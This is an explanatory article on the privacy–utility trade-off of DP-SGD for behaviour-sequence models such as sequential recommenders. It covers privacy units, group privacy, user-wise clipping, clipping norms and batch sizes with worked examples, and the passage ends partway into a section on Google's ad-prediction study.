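# The Privacy–Utility Trade-off of DP-SGD on Behavioural Sequence Data

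## How a behaviour model is trained with DP-SGD

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) trains neural networks while placing a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the trained model. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues gave the method its current form in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). Earlier researchers had already added noise to the same training procedure, and the main advance of 2016 was a much tighter calculation of the privacy lost in each training step. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) describes DP-SGD as the standard technique for private deep learning. Google and Meta both use it, according to *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026).

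To enforce the limit, DP-SGD discards part of the training signal and adds random noise to the rest. As a result, the model usually predicts less well than one trained without DP-SGD, and training takes more computation. Researchers call this loss of utility in exchange for privacy the privacy–utility trade-off. Its severity depends heavily on the data, and several properties of behaviour sequences make it worse.

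### Predicting the next item

A behaviour sequence is a list of one person's actions in time order, such as items bought, pages clicked, places visited or words typed. For example, a shopper named Ana makes five purchases in this order: a tent, a sleeping bag, a camping stove, a gas canister and a head torch. Next-item prediction means predicting the next entry in a sequence from the earlier ones. Hu and Fang (2023), in *Towards Differential Privacy in Sequential Recommendation*, contrast next-item prediction with older recommender systems, which treat a person's actions as a static, unordered collection. In a sequence, the actions depend on one another, and the latest may matter most.

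One history provides several training examples. The model should predict the sleeping bag from "tent", and the stove from "tent, sleeping bag". *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation* (Kang and McAuley, 2018) uses a common split that keeps each person's last action for testing and the one before it for tuning. For Ana, the head torch is the test item, the gas canister is used for tuning, and only the first three purchases train the model.

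Neural networks work on numbers, so a behaviour model begins with an embedding table, which stores one learned vector for each item. Kang and McAuley's model, SASRec, uses the same table to represent the history and to score every candidate for the next purchase. The table can be much larger than the rest of the network. One of their datasets, reviews of Amazon beauty products, has 57,289 items. At 50 numbers per item, the table holds about 2.9 million learned values, while the rest of the network has roughly 30,000.

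Two families of network turn the vectors into a prediction:

- A recurrent network processes the history one event at a time and carries forward a hidden state, a vector that summarises the events so far. In the gated recurrent unit (GRU), the new state is a weighted mix of the old state and a candidate computed from the latest item. A learned "gate" sets the weights, and so decides how much of the past to keep. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds a separate memory cell with three gates, which control what the cell forgets, what it takes in and what it passes on.
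- A transformer carries no running state. At each position it computes a weight for every event up to that point and forms a weighted sum, an operation called attention. When it predicts Ana's head torch, it might put most weight on the tent, four purchases back. SASRec blocks all weights on later events, since these would give away the answer.

Hidasi, Karatzoglou and colleagues (2015) introduced GRUs to recommendation in *Session-based Recommendations with Recurrent Neural Networks*. *Efficient Sequential Recommendation for Long Term User Interest Via Personalization* (2026) describes the progression from that work through SASRec to generative recommenders with up to 1.5 trillion parameters. Smaller transformers are still favoured, and *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) lists SASRec and its relative BERT4Rec as the state of the art for next-item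 prediction.

### HIT@10 and NDCG@10

Papers in this area often report HIT@10 and NDCG@10. HIT@10 is the share of test cases in which the true next item is among the model's top ten. NDCG@10 also gives more credit when the true item ranks higher. With one true item per case, each case scores 1/log₂(rank + 1) if that item is in the top ten and zero otherwise.

Suppose the true item ranks 1st, 3rd, 7th and 25th for four shoppers. Three of these ranks are in the top ten, so HIT@10 is 0.75. The NDCG contributions are 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0, with a mean of 0.46.

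Both scores depend on how many candidate items are ranked. Kang and McAuley save computation by ranking the true item against 100 randomly drawn others. A random ordering of that list would reach a HIT@10 of about 0.10, compared with about 0.0002 for the full beauty catalogue. HIT@10 figures from two papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use comparable candidate lists.

### Leaks and the definition of differential privacy

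A network with millions of parameters can fit the peculiarities of single records along with the general pattern. Its outputs on training records then tend to differ from its outputs on similar records that it never trained on. Membership inference attacks use this difference to try to tell whether a given record or person was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks on a user's whole history from attacks on a single interaction. An attack on Ana's whole history may reveal only that she is a customer, while an attack on a single interaction can reveal that she bought a particular medical product.

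Such attacks are difficult because outsiders often see only a short list of recommendations, without scores. Ana's list may also resemble her purchases simply because other campers bought the same things, so the attacker has to separate her influence from theirs, as He and colleagues point out. These obstacles don't rule out an attack, which is why we want a guarantee that holds against every attack.

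Differential privacy (DP) is a guarantee of that kind. Let D be a training set and D′ the same set with one unit of data added or removed. The unit may be one event, one training example or everything from one person. A randomised training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Let S be the set of trained models that would lead an attacker to conclude that Ana's data were in the training set. Suppose the attacker wrongly concludes this 1% of the time when her data are absent. When her data are present, the attacker can correctly conclude this at most e^ε times 1% of the time, plus δ. At ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is 1.1 and the limit is 1.1% plus δ, so the attack is nearly useless. At ε = 1, the factor is 2.7. At ε = 5, it is 148, which leaves almost no restriction on an event this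 rare. At ε = 0, the output would not depend on the data, and the model would have learned nothing.

The term δ allows for exceptions to the ε bound. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) explains why δ is usually kept far below one over the number of records. A procedure could satisfy the definition and still expose each record outright with probability δ. With 50,000 shoppers, δ = 0.001 would allow an average of 50 exposures, and δ = 0.000001 would allow an average of 0.05.

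Abadi and colleagues assume an adversary who knows the training method, has the model's parameters and may even control all the other training records. The guarantee holds against this adversary, but it covers only what Ana's participation adds. If other people's purchases teach the model that tent owners buy gas canisters, anyone who knows that Ana owns a tent can guess that she buys them too. This inference does not violate differential privacy.

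### The algorithm

Ordinary stochastic gradient descent draws a random batch of training data and computes the gradient, a list with one number per parameter that gives the direction in which the prediction error rises fastest. It then moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction, and repeats these steps many thousands of times.

One could train a model like this and add noise to the finished parameters. Abadi and colleagues explain why that fails: nobody has a useful, tight bound on how far one record can shift the end result of a long training run, and enough noise for the worst case would destroy the model. Within a single step, however, the influence of one record is easy to bound. DP-SGD therefore changes the step:

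1. Sample a batch by including each unit independently with a fixed probability.
2. Compute the gradient of each unit separately.
3. Clip each gradient to the clipping norm C. A gradient longer than C shrinks to length C and keeps its direction, while a shorter one stays as it is.
4. Sum the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the sum, with standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise multiplier.
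6. Divide by the batch size.
7. Multiply by the learning rate and subtract the result from the parameters.

Raw gradients have no upper limit on their length, so without clipping, one unusual shopper could shift their sum by any amount, and no fixed amount of noise would hide the shift. Clipping limits each unit's effect on the sum to at most C, and the added noise has a standard deviation of σC. Many developers clip gradients for stability, but usually after averaging, which does not protect individuals.

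After the noise is added, no computation on the result can weaken the privacy guarantee unless it uses the raw data again. Ponomareva and colleagues call this property invariance to post-processing. Because of it, the guarantee also covers every intermediate version of the model and all its later predictions. Each further training step does use the data again, so a privacy accountant adds up the privacy loss from all the steps into a total ε and δ. As *What is the Cost of Differential Privacy for Deep Learning-Based Trajectory Generation?* (2025) notes, developers can also choose the total ε and δ first and then calculate the noise multiplier that meets them.

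The division in the sixth step can weaken the privacy guarantee if the divisor depends on the data. Abadi and colleagues divide by the expected batch size, which is the sampling probability times the number of records, and some later variants divide by the actual size. In both cases, Ana's presence changes the divisor as well as the sum, so the spread of the noise also changes slightly. Wang and colleagues show that these changes accumulate over the coordinates of a large model and can make the guarantee for a step weaker than the one usually stated. They found such divisors in successive versions of Opacus, Meta's DP-SGD library. Dividing by a constant chosen independently of the data avoids the problem because it is only post-processing.

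Notation also varies between papers. *Delving into Differentially Private Transformer* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2024) places the noise term outside the average. Taken literally, its noise multiplier corresponds to σC divided by the batch size, so the same symbol can stand for very different amounts of noise in two papers.

### One update by hand

A toy model has two parameters, both currently at 1, and trains on a batch of three shoppers. The privacy unit is a shopper's whole history, the clipping norm is C = 1 and the noise multiplier is σ = 1.

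| Shopper | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Ben | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, −0.4) |
| Chloe | (0, −2) | 2 | (0, −1) |

The clipped gradients sum to (0.9, −0.6). The noise has standard deviation 1 in each coordinate; suppose the draw is (−1.2, 0.3). The noisy sum is then (−0.3, −0.3), and dividing it by a preset batch size of 3 gives (−0.1, −0.1). With a learning rate of 0.5, both parameters rise from 1 to 1.05.

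Ordinary training would have averaged the raw gradients to (1.1, 0.53) and lowered the parameters to 0.45 and 0.73. The private update moved both parameters in the wrong direction, for different reasons. In the second coordinate, clipping alone reversed the sign, because it cut Ana's large gradient by more than Chloe's. In the first, the clipped sum still had the right sign, but the noise reversed it. A batch of three is unrealistically small. The noise on the sum stays the same size however many shoppers contribute, so with 3,000 of them its contribution to the average would be a thousand times smaller, but the distortion from clipping would not shrink in that way.

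### Noise in training and noise in the data

Some systems protect behaviour data by altering the histories. In *Bayesian Privacy Guarantee for User History in Sequential Recommendation Using Randomised Response*, Mu and Lim (2025) randomly replace items with similar ones before a history goes to the recommender. In their example of four novels, each title stays with probability 0.54 and is otherwise replaced by a fixed alternative, such as "Persuasion" for "Pride and Prejudice". Their guarantee limits the odds that an attacker reconstructs the entire history, but it is not differential privacy, and each title in the released list is still more likely than not to be the true one. Hu and Fang perturb users' personal attributes at the input and also add noise inside the network where it aggregates information from the sequence.

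DP-SGD trains on unaltered histories, so Ana has to trust the company that holds them. The guarantee covers what the company releases after training. If she does not trust the company, local differential privacy is a stricter alternative. Her device randomises her data before sending them, and any two possible histories must produce almost indistinguishable reports. Ponomareva and colleagues rank the input as the hardest place to add privacy, because the altered data must be safe for every later use, including direct inspection.

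DP-SGD's guarantee covers only the use of Ana's data in training. To recommend something to her, the model takes her current history as input, and the recommendations may reveal that history to anyone who sees them.

### What makes behaviour data hard

Hidasi and colleagues estimate that even a medium-sized web shop has tens of thousands of items, and that larger sites have hundreds of thousands or a few million. Each item needs its own row in the embedding table, and DP-SGD adds noise to every row at every step, including the rows for items that nobody in the batch bought.

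Behavioural datasets often contain few actions per user or item. In Kang and McAuley's beauty data, the average user has 7.6 actions and the average item 6.9, even after they removed every user and item with fewer than five. The shopping clicks that Hidasi and colleagues used average about four per session. The MovieLens-1M film ratings are much denser, with 164 actions per user and 289 per item, so good results on them are weak evidence that a method will work on shopping data. Developers of image and language models often make up for scarce private data by starting from a model trained on public data, but Ding and colleagues observe that commercial recommenders have no obvious equivalent.

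The data are also heavily skewed, which averages don't show. A few products account for much of the activity, while most appear only a few times each. Differential privacy affects predictions for these rare products most, because it limits what a model can learn from any one record and few records contain them. HIT@10 can miss this loss of accuracy, since most test cases involve popular products.

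Behaviour is also personal and repetitive. People reorder the same coffee and take the same route to work. Hidasi and colleagues include a baseline that recommends the most frequent items in the current session, and they describe it as strong wherever repetition is common. A privately trained model can still learn the general tendency to repeat, because many people share it, and then apply it to whatever history it receives as input. SASRec suits this approach because it computes its representation of a user from recent actions instead of storing a vector for each person. Some older models do store such a vector, and only that person's actions shape it directly. If the privacy guarantee covers all of a person's data, the vector can therefore hold little except noise.

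## Whether the guarantee covers an event, a sequence or a person

The developer decides what counts as one unit of data in the definition of differential privacy. The choice matters a great deal for behavioural data because each person leaves many similar records. If one company trains with ε = 1 for each purchase and another with ε = 1 for each customer, both report the same ε, but the per-purchase guarantee gives a customer who makes many purchases far less protection.

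| Privacy unit | What the guarantee hides about Ana | What has weaker protection |
|---|---|---|
| One event | Whether she bought the camping stove | Her interest in camping, which all five purchases reveal |
| One training example | One sequence or window from her history | Anything that recurs in her other examples |
| One user-month | Everything she did in one month | Habits that last longer than a month |
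| One user | Everything under her account | Activity under a second account, and facts about her in other people's data |

The main weakness of the smaller units is that one person's information can repeat across several of them. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer who talks to a banking assistant several times. The customer's account number may appear in many of these conversations, so a model could memorise it even though the guarantee covers each conversation. More generally, the weakness arises because examples from one user depend on one another (*Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, 2025).

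VaultGemma, a language model pretrained from scratch with differential privacy, has a sequence-level guarantee, according to *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026). The word "sequence" can mislead here because it means one piece of training text, and one person may have written many such pieces.

Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues recommend user-level or larger units wherever possible. They also warn that in practice a "user" is an account or some other identifier, because no dataset links every record to the right person. The meaning of ε also depends on whether the guarantee is for replacing a unit or for adding or removing one. At the same ε, the guarantee for replacement is about twice as strong.

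### Group privacy

If training satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy for one record, a weaker guarantee follows for a person with k records. Imagine removing Ana's records one at a time. Each removal multiplies the limit on the probability by e^ε and adds another δ, and later removals also multiply the δs that came before. After k removals, the guarantee for Ana is

(kε, k·e^((k−1)ε)·δ).

If each purchase record is protected with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the group-privacy rule gives a customer with two records an ε of 2. With 20 records, her ε is 20 and her δ is 20 · e¹⁹ · 10⁻⁶, or about 3,570. This guarantees nothing, because no probability exceeds 1 and so every training procedure meets the condition, including one that publishes her purchases. With the same per-record settings, her δ passes 1 at 13 records.

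The model hasn't necessarily exposed Ana, because the rule has to hold for every private algorithm and so ignores how DP-SGD samples its data. Suppose each batch includes each record with probability 1%. Then 82% of batches contain none of Ana's 20 records, and only 1.7% contain two or more. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) built an accountant that treats the number of a user's records in a batch as a random draw and computes the exact worst-case privacy loss. In their tests, ε grew almost linearly with the number of records per user, whereas under the generic rule it grew exponentially.

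### Three routes to user-level privacy

The simplest way to make the guarantee cover a person is to give each person exactly one training example. If the developer trains on Ana's whole history as one sequence and clips that sequence's gradient, ordinary DP-SGD protects her as a user. A recommendation benchmark discussed later does this. When the data are separate records, the developer can keep one per person at random, but *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) warns that this introduces a truncation bias.

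A developer who wants to use more data from each person can set a contribution cap of k records per user. The developer then sets the noise with a group-privacy calculation and trains on the capped dataset with ordinary DP-SGD. This needs few changes to existing software.

User-wise DP-SGD changes the training step instead:

1. Sample users, each with the same fixed probability.
2. Draw up to k records from each sampled user.
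3. Average the gradients of those records, which gives one gradient per user.
4. Clip each user's averaged gradient to length C.
5. Finish the step as in ordinary DP-SGD, with a preset number of users as the divisor.

Ana can now shift the sum by at most C, however many records she has. The ordinary privacy accountant applies, with users in place of records.

Averaging can also reduce the noise. If Ana's gradients point in different directions, they partly cancel, and their average is shorter than a typical single gradient. The developer can then choose a smaller clipping norm. In the most favourable case that Charles and colleagues consider, the average's length is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records. If all her gradients point the same way, averaging does not reduce the noise.

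Adding records per person still helps less than adding people. *Learning with User-Level Privacy* (Levy, Sun and colleagues, 2021) found that, in several theoretical settings, the error added by privacy protection falls in inverse proportion to the number of users, but only to the square root of the number of records per user. Quadrupling the records per user would halve this error, while quadrupling the number of users would cut it to a quarter.

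### Group privacy against user-wise DP-SGD

The best direct comparisons use text. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 125-million-parameter language model, on two datasets. The Enron set has 240,173 training emails, and the privacy unit is the sender. The median number of emails per sender is 2, the mean is 13.2 and the maximum is 5,049. Shopping data is skewed in much the same way. The BookSum set has 9,600 training records from book summaries, and the privacy unit is the book.

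For each method they tuned the training settings and reported the best perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better:

| ε | Emails, group privacy | Emails, user-wise | Books, group privacy | Books, user-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.28 | 35.08 | 27.50 | 27.43 |
| 1 | 33.50 | 33.36 | 27.41 | 27.29 |
| 3 | 31.01 | 30.98 | 27.17 | 27.15 |
| 8 | 28.51 | 28.32 | 27.00 | 27.02 |

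User-wise DP-SGD does better in seven of the eight comparisons, but never by more than 0.2, and other results in the same study vary by more than that. At ε = 1 on the emails, user-wise DP-SGD had a perplexity of 34.4 with two records per user, 35.0 with five and 34.0 with ten, although one would expect steady improvement. The choice of method also matters far less than the privacy guarantee, since perplexity on the emails was 18.6 without noise.

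The book results are even less informative. The averages imply only about 184 books, and perplexity barely changes when ε rises from 0.5 to 8. Without noise, perplexity was 24.1.

Group privacy was also at a disadvantage because Chua and colleagues repeated emails to bring senders with fewer than k emails up to k, and at least half of the senders had no more than two. But it benefited from a tight accountant like the one described above, which replaced the generic rule they had used in an earlier version.

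Charles and colleagues ran a larger comparison with a 350-million-parameter model. They used 136 million Stack Overflow examples from 342,477 users, and 708,241 news articles grouped by web domain into 8,759 "users". Both methods had the same computing budget, measured in gradients per step. User-wise sampling did at least as well in every Stack Overflow setting, and its advantage was largest with small ε and large computing budgets. On the news data, it did better in many settings but not all.

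*Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025), a later account by two of the researchers, confirms that user-wise sampling usually performs better. It reports exceptions, at least for news, when the computing budget is small or the privacy requirement is strict, whereas the 2024 paper found user-wise sampling especially strong under strict privacy (small ε). Both report that user-wise sampling needs a large computing budget to show its advantage.

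The news figures need particular care, because the main privacy calculation assumed ten times as many users as the data contained. Both research groups also calculated ε for independently sampled batches but trained on shuffled data, which can give weaker privacy. This mismatch affects the stated guarantees more than the ranking of the methods.

User-wise clipping is still used. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) applies it to the Enron emails while learning how to weight public datasets, so that people with many emails cannot dominate an update. For behaviour models, the evidence mildly favours user-wise DP-SGD, mostly for developers who can use large batches.

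### What a contribution cap costs

Capping each person's contribution at k records reduces accuracy. A low cap discards data, and a high cap requires more noise because the guarantee must hold for someone who contributes all k records.

In the email experiments, lowering the cap from ten emails to two without adding noise raised perplexity from 19.5 to 23.0, only because the model saw less data. Ten was still the best cap at ε = 8, but the stricter privacy of ε = 1 favoured a cap of five, which gave a perplexity of 34.3, compared with 35.7 for two and 35.2 for ten.

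Charles and colleagues found that a cap near the median number of records per user, about 128 for Stack Overflow and 16 for the news data, worked well for group privacy across budgets and values of ε. Because the median depends on private data, a developer should compute it with a private algorithm.

The choice of k, the number of examples drawn from each user, mainly affects how user-wise DP-SGD allocates computation. On Stack Overflow at ε = 4, it was better to raise the number of users per batch to 512 before drawing more than one example from each.

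How much data a cap removes depends on how unevenly purchases are spread across customers. Suppose 90 customers have 5 purchases each and 10 customers have 500 each. A cap of 5 per customer keeps only 500 of the 5,450 purchases, and all the removed purchases come from the ten heavy customers. If those customers buy different things from everyone else, the model learns much less about those things. User-wise DP-SGD can draw different purchases from the heavy customers at each step, so it need not discard any permanently, but it still limits each heavy customer to the same influence per step as a light one.

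Capping each person's records is harder when a record belongs to several people. A message concerns both its sender and its receiver, and a shared account may record a whole household. Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Data Too*, studied this problem with 1.7 million research abstracts, treating every author as a user. A cap of two abstracts per author left 370,019 abstracts, about 22% of the total. Their selection method favoured abstracts with few authors, because these count towards fewer people's caps.

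To measure the resulting bias, they trained another model on a random subset of the same size with the same noise. The model trained on the capped selection did noticeably worse, about as if ε had fallen by a factor of √2 or more, because the cap tends to exclude papers with many authors, which turned out to be better training data. Finding the largest selection that respects such a cap is computationally intractable in general, but their simple method came within about 1.5% of the optimum where they could check it. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (2025) presents a version that runs across many machines.

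### Overlapping windows

Forecasting models usually train on windows cut from long series. Suppose Ana's watch records her step count every day for a year, and the model learns to predict 7 days from the previous 28. Each window covers 35 days and the windows overlap, so one day can appear in 35 of them. If the privacy loss is calculated with each window as an independent record, ε covers a change to one window, but changing one day's step count can alter all 35.

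Next-item prediction has the same problem. If each training example uses Ana's full history so far, her tent purchase appears in every later example, so a per-example guarantee does not protect the purchase to the same degree.

Schuchardt, Dalirrooyfard and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Amplification by Structured Subsampling for Deep Differentially Private Time Series Forecasting*, calculated the privacy loss for this kind of sampling. Ignoring the overlap understates the loss, while assuming that every window contains the sensitive reading overstates it. They instead follow the two random choices that form a batch: which series to use, and where to cut the window. For a series of length L, a context of length L_C and a forecast of length L_F, a random window contains a given reading with probability

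r = (L_C + L_F) / (L − L_F + 1).

For Ana's watch, r is 35/359, or about 0.10. If a batch also uses one series in ten, her reading affects a given step with probability about 0.01. When it does, changing the reading replaces one clipped gradient with another, which can shift the sum of gradients by up to 2C. These quantities and the noise multiplier determine the guarantee.

The developer can fill a batch with several windows from each of a few series, or with one window from each of many. Schuchardt and colleagues proved that one window per series gives the least privacy loss per pass when training goes through the series in a fixed order. One window per series also gave less privacy loss in their numerical tests over 100 steps with the series chosen at random.

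They then trained four kinds of network on road traffic data with δ = 10⁻⁷. DeepAR, a recurrent network, performed best. Its forecast error was 0.124 without privacy, 0.142 at ε = 2, 0.145 at ε = 1 and 0.157 at ε = 0.5. Even at ε = 0.5, all four networks beat a simple seasonal forecast, which had an error of 0.251.

The test that found a modest 27% increase in error at ε = 0.5 used one reading in one series as the privacy unit. A driver who passes ten sensors changes ten series, which is more than this guarantee covers. The paper also defines a "user-level" guarantee, which covers a chosen number of readings within one series. With hospital data, for example, a 14-day version would protect several short visits to one hospital that total 14 days. The guarantee is user-level in the ordinary sense only if it covers everything the person contributed.

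If each series belongs to one person, the developer can avoid the overlap problem by protecting the whole series. Sampling people and taking one random window from each is user-wise DP-SGD with k = 1, and that guarantee does not depend on how many windows share a reading.

### SwiftKey's relaxed author sampling

In *Privacy-Preserving Transformers*, Abouelenin, Abdelrehim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model for Microsoft's SwiftKey keyboard on text typed by users, aiming to protect each user. Some users had about 67,000 sentences and others only 20. To stop a few people from dominating the batches, the researchers drew sentences uniformly but allowed each user only once per batch. This method, which they call "relaxed author sampling", improved the model's predictions.

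The once-per-batch rule limits each user's effect on a step to C, as user-wise DP-SGD does. However, standard user-level accounting also assumes that every user is equally likely to enter a batch, and here people who type more enter more often. *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy* (2025) explains that privacy loss grows with the sampling rate, so unequal rates need separate accounting.

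Under the published settings, some users can appear in far more batches than others. The smaller training set had 280 million sentences from 1.9 million users, and each batch held about 65,500 sentences. If all users were equally likely to appear, each would be in 3.4% of batches. Under uniform sentence sampling, a user with 20 sentences would be in about 0.5% of batches. A user with 67,000 sentences would have about 16 in an average batch before the once-per-batch rule, so they would appear in nearly every batch.

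No single standard sampling rate describes this scheme correctly. The SwiftKey paper defines the rate, in its introduction to differential privacy, as batch size divided by the total size of the training data. That is 0.02% when counted in sentences, which is too low even for the user with 20 sentences, and 3.4% when counted in users, which is still far too low for the heaviest user. The paper's description of relaxed author sampling includes no separate calculation for heavy users, so its target of ε = 14 does not establish a guarantee of that strength for them.

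The sampling rate can greatly affect the privacy guarantee. In one example from *INO-SGD* (2026), a study of methods that deliberately give people different levels of privacy, raising the rate from 1.9% to 19% at the same noise raises ε from 0.6 to 8. SwiftKey's main training run made 28,000 updates with δ = 10⁻⁸. At those settings, a standard calculation for Gaussian noise gives a noise multiplier of about 77 for ε = 14 if a user is in every batch, compared with roughly 3 if the user is in 3.4% of batches.

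A developer could calculate ε at the heaviest user's sampling rate, which gives a valid guarantee but requires much more noise. Capping the number of sentences per user before sampling would lower that maximum rate. If the developer instead sampled users uniformly and drew one sentence from each, the standard accountant would apply directly, but the model would learn less from the people who type most.

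## How clipping, noise and batch size affect accuracy

Clipping and noise both add error to the gradient in DP-SGD. Clipping causes bias, an error that tends to point the same way at every step and so builds up during training. The added noise causes variance, an error that points in a new random direction at every step and partly cancels over time. Whether a model can learn with a noise multiplier of 3 depends on its batch size and number of parameters.

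### The length of the noise

After the division by the batch size B, the noise has standard deviation σC/B in every coordinate. The squared length of a vector is the sum of its squared coordinates. With d parameters, the squared length of the noise therefore averages d(σC/B)², and its typical length is

σC√d / B.

The signal is the average of the clipped gradients. It can't be longer than C, because no single clipped gradient is. Take a small model with d = 100,000, C = 1 and σ = 1. The square root of d is about 316, so the noise has a length of about 4.9 at B = 64 and 0.31 at B = 1,024, against a signal of length at most 1. Larger models need larger batches to reach the same ratio:

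| Parameters | B = 64 | B = 1,024 | B = 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4.9 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| 2.9 million (SASRec on the beauty data) | 27 | 1.7 | 0.10 |
| 78 million (a Google ad model, described below) | 138 | 8.6 | 0.54 |

The signal is usually much shorter than 1 because shoppers' gradients point in different directions and partly cancel. Once nearly all gradients are longer than C, lowering C further does not improve the signal-to-noise ratio, because it shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor.

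A model can learn even when the noise in each step is longer than the signal, because over T steps the length of the summed noise grows only with √T, while a steady signal grows with T. In the small model with B = 64, the summed noise after 100 steps has a length of about 49, compared with 100 for a steady signal of full length.

Unfortunately, more steps also require more noise per step for the same ε. Monzio Compagnoni, Stanghellini and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings*, use an approximation from Abadi and colleagues in which σ is proportional to q√(T·log(1/δ))/ε. Here q is the sampling rate, which equals B/n for a dataset of n units. Dividing the total noise, σC√(dT)/B, by the largest possible total signal, CT, then gives a ratio proportional to

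√(d·log(1/δ)) / (nε).

The ratio depends only on the number of model parameters d, the number of privacy units n and the privacy budget ε, because the batch size, clipping norm and number of steps cancel. Doubling n or cutting d to a quarter allows half the ε at the same ratio. If the guarantee covers users, n counts people, so a million purchases by 20,000 customers give n = 20,000. The approximation holds only for long training runs with plenty of noise, and the ratio ignores clipping bias. Still, Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues derive a limit for well-tuned DP-SGD that depends on d, n and ε in the same way. This dependence explains much of the difficulty with behaviour data, where a large embedding table raises d and user-level privacy lowers n.

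### Choosing the clipping norm

Raising the clipping norm C reduces the bias from clipping, but the variance of the noise rises with C², as *Beyond Uniform Lipschitz Condition in Differentially Private Optimization* (2022) explains. Clipping would cause no bias if C were set to a known upper limit on gradient length, but neural networks have no useful limit of this kind.

Developers often lower the learning rate to cope with noisy gradients. This does not cure clipping bias. *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (2023) shows that without clipping, smaller steps let training settle closer to the optimum, while with clipping the improvement stops at a floor. A more recent bound, in *Curvature-Aware Clipping* (2026), separates the sources of error:

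- an optimisation error, which falls with more steps and rises if the learning rate is too small;
- an error from sampling and privacy noise, which grows with the learning rate and the number of parameters;
- a clipping bias, which does not depend on the learning rate and shrinks as C² grows.

The best C balances the last two of these errors. Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, calculated the value that minimises the squared error of a single step. Their formula becomes simple if all B gradients in a batch are identical and have length ℓ. Clipping then removes B(ℓ − C) from the length of the sum, and the noise adds σ²C²d to the squared error. The total, B²(ℓ − C)² + σ²C²d, is smallest at

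C = ℓ / (1 + σ²d/B²).

With d = 100,000 and B = 1,024, the best C is 0.91ℓ at σ = 1 and 0.54ℓ at σ = 3. This follows the usual rule that a smaller ε requires more noise, which lowers the best C.

In their experiments, however, Rehn and colleagues found that a larger C could work better under stricter privacy. They fine-tuned pretrained image and text models with many combinations of clipping norm, batch size and learning rate. On SUN397, a set of about 87,000 photographs of 397 kinds of scene, a small image model did best with a larger C when ε was small. This is consistent with the formula, because the best C also rises with the length of the gradients. The model learns less under heavy noise, so more examples remain badly predicted and keep producing long gradients. A weaker pretrained model or a harder dataset had the same effect.

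None of these tests used behaviour data. Many purchases stay hard to predict for a recommender trained from scratch, so the same effect is plausible there, but the evidence doesn't show that it outweighs the usual rule. Given these results, a developer who tightens ε should test clipping norms both above and below the old one.

A test of the clipping norm C has to vary the learning rate too. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that if C is so small that every gradient exceeds it, halving C and doubling the learning rate leaves the update unchanged. Comparing clipping norms at one fixed learning rate therefore partly compares step sizes. Once C exceeds the length of every gradient, raising it further only adds noise, and accuracy soon collapses.

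### Why large batches help until too few steps remain

A larger batch divides the noise by a larger number, but it also includes each person more often, which requires a larger σ to keep the same ε. To work out the net effect, *Subsampling is not Magic* (Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela, 2024) splits the variance of the gradient into a part from drawing a random batch and a part from the privacy noise. The noise part is proportional to (σ/q)², where q is the sampling rate.

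"Subsampling is not Magic" proves that, as the number of steps grows without limit, the noise level σ needed for a given ε becomes proportional to the sampling rate q. The ratio σ/q then stays the same whatever the batch size, so a larger batch only reduces the variation from sampling. The paper's calculations show that in shorter runs larger batches also reduce the privacy noise, and that small sampling rates perform worst.

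That comparison holds the number of steps fixed, so doubling the batch size doubles the computation. But a developer with a fixed computing budget can make only a certain number of passes through the data, called epochs, so doubling the batch size halves the number of steps. If the batch contains the entire dataset, eight epochs allow only eight updates.

Rehn and colleagues studied training over a fixed number of epochs, where each example contributes to the sums of gradients equally often whatever the batch size. They therefore looked at the noise accumulated over the whole run, which has standard deviation σ√T in units of C. At small ε, this quantity was nearly constant over a wide range of batch sizes, so beyond a certain point larger batches barely reduced the noise and left the model with too few steps. On CIFAR-100, a set of 50,000 small training images, good accuracy required at least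 about 20 steps. Over eight epochs, this rules out batches of more than about 20,000 images.

Their rule is to take as many steps as possible without raising the accumulated noise, provided the run meets a minimum number of steps. That minimum varies between datasets, and 20 steps are enough only because the model was pretrained on public images. A recommender trained from scratch would need many more. With 50,000 shoppers and 5,000 in each batch, one epoch is 10 steps, so even 1,000 steps would take 100 epochs.

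### Google's ad-prediction study

Denison, Ghazi and colleagues (2023), in *Private Ad Modeling with DP-SGD*, measured these effects on advertising data. Each training example describes one ad, and the models do not process a person's actions as a sequence. The study is still relevant because the data are sparse logs of behaviour and most of the inputs pass through large embedding tables.

They trained models for three tasks:

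- predicting whether someone will click on an ad, using a public dataset of about 40 million examples from the advertising company Criteo;
- predicting whether a click will lead to a conversion, such as a purchase, using private data;
- predicting the number of conversions after a click, also using private data.

Each Criteo example has 13 numerical features, 26 categorical features and a label for whether the user clicked. The researchers trained on the earliest 80% of the data and tested on the latest 10%. The network had about 78 million parameters.

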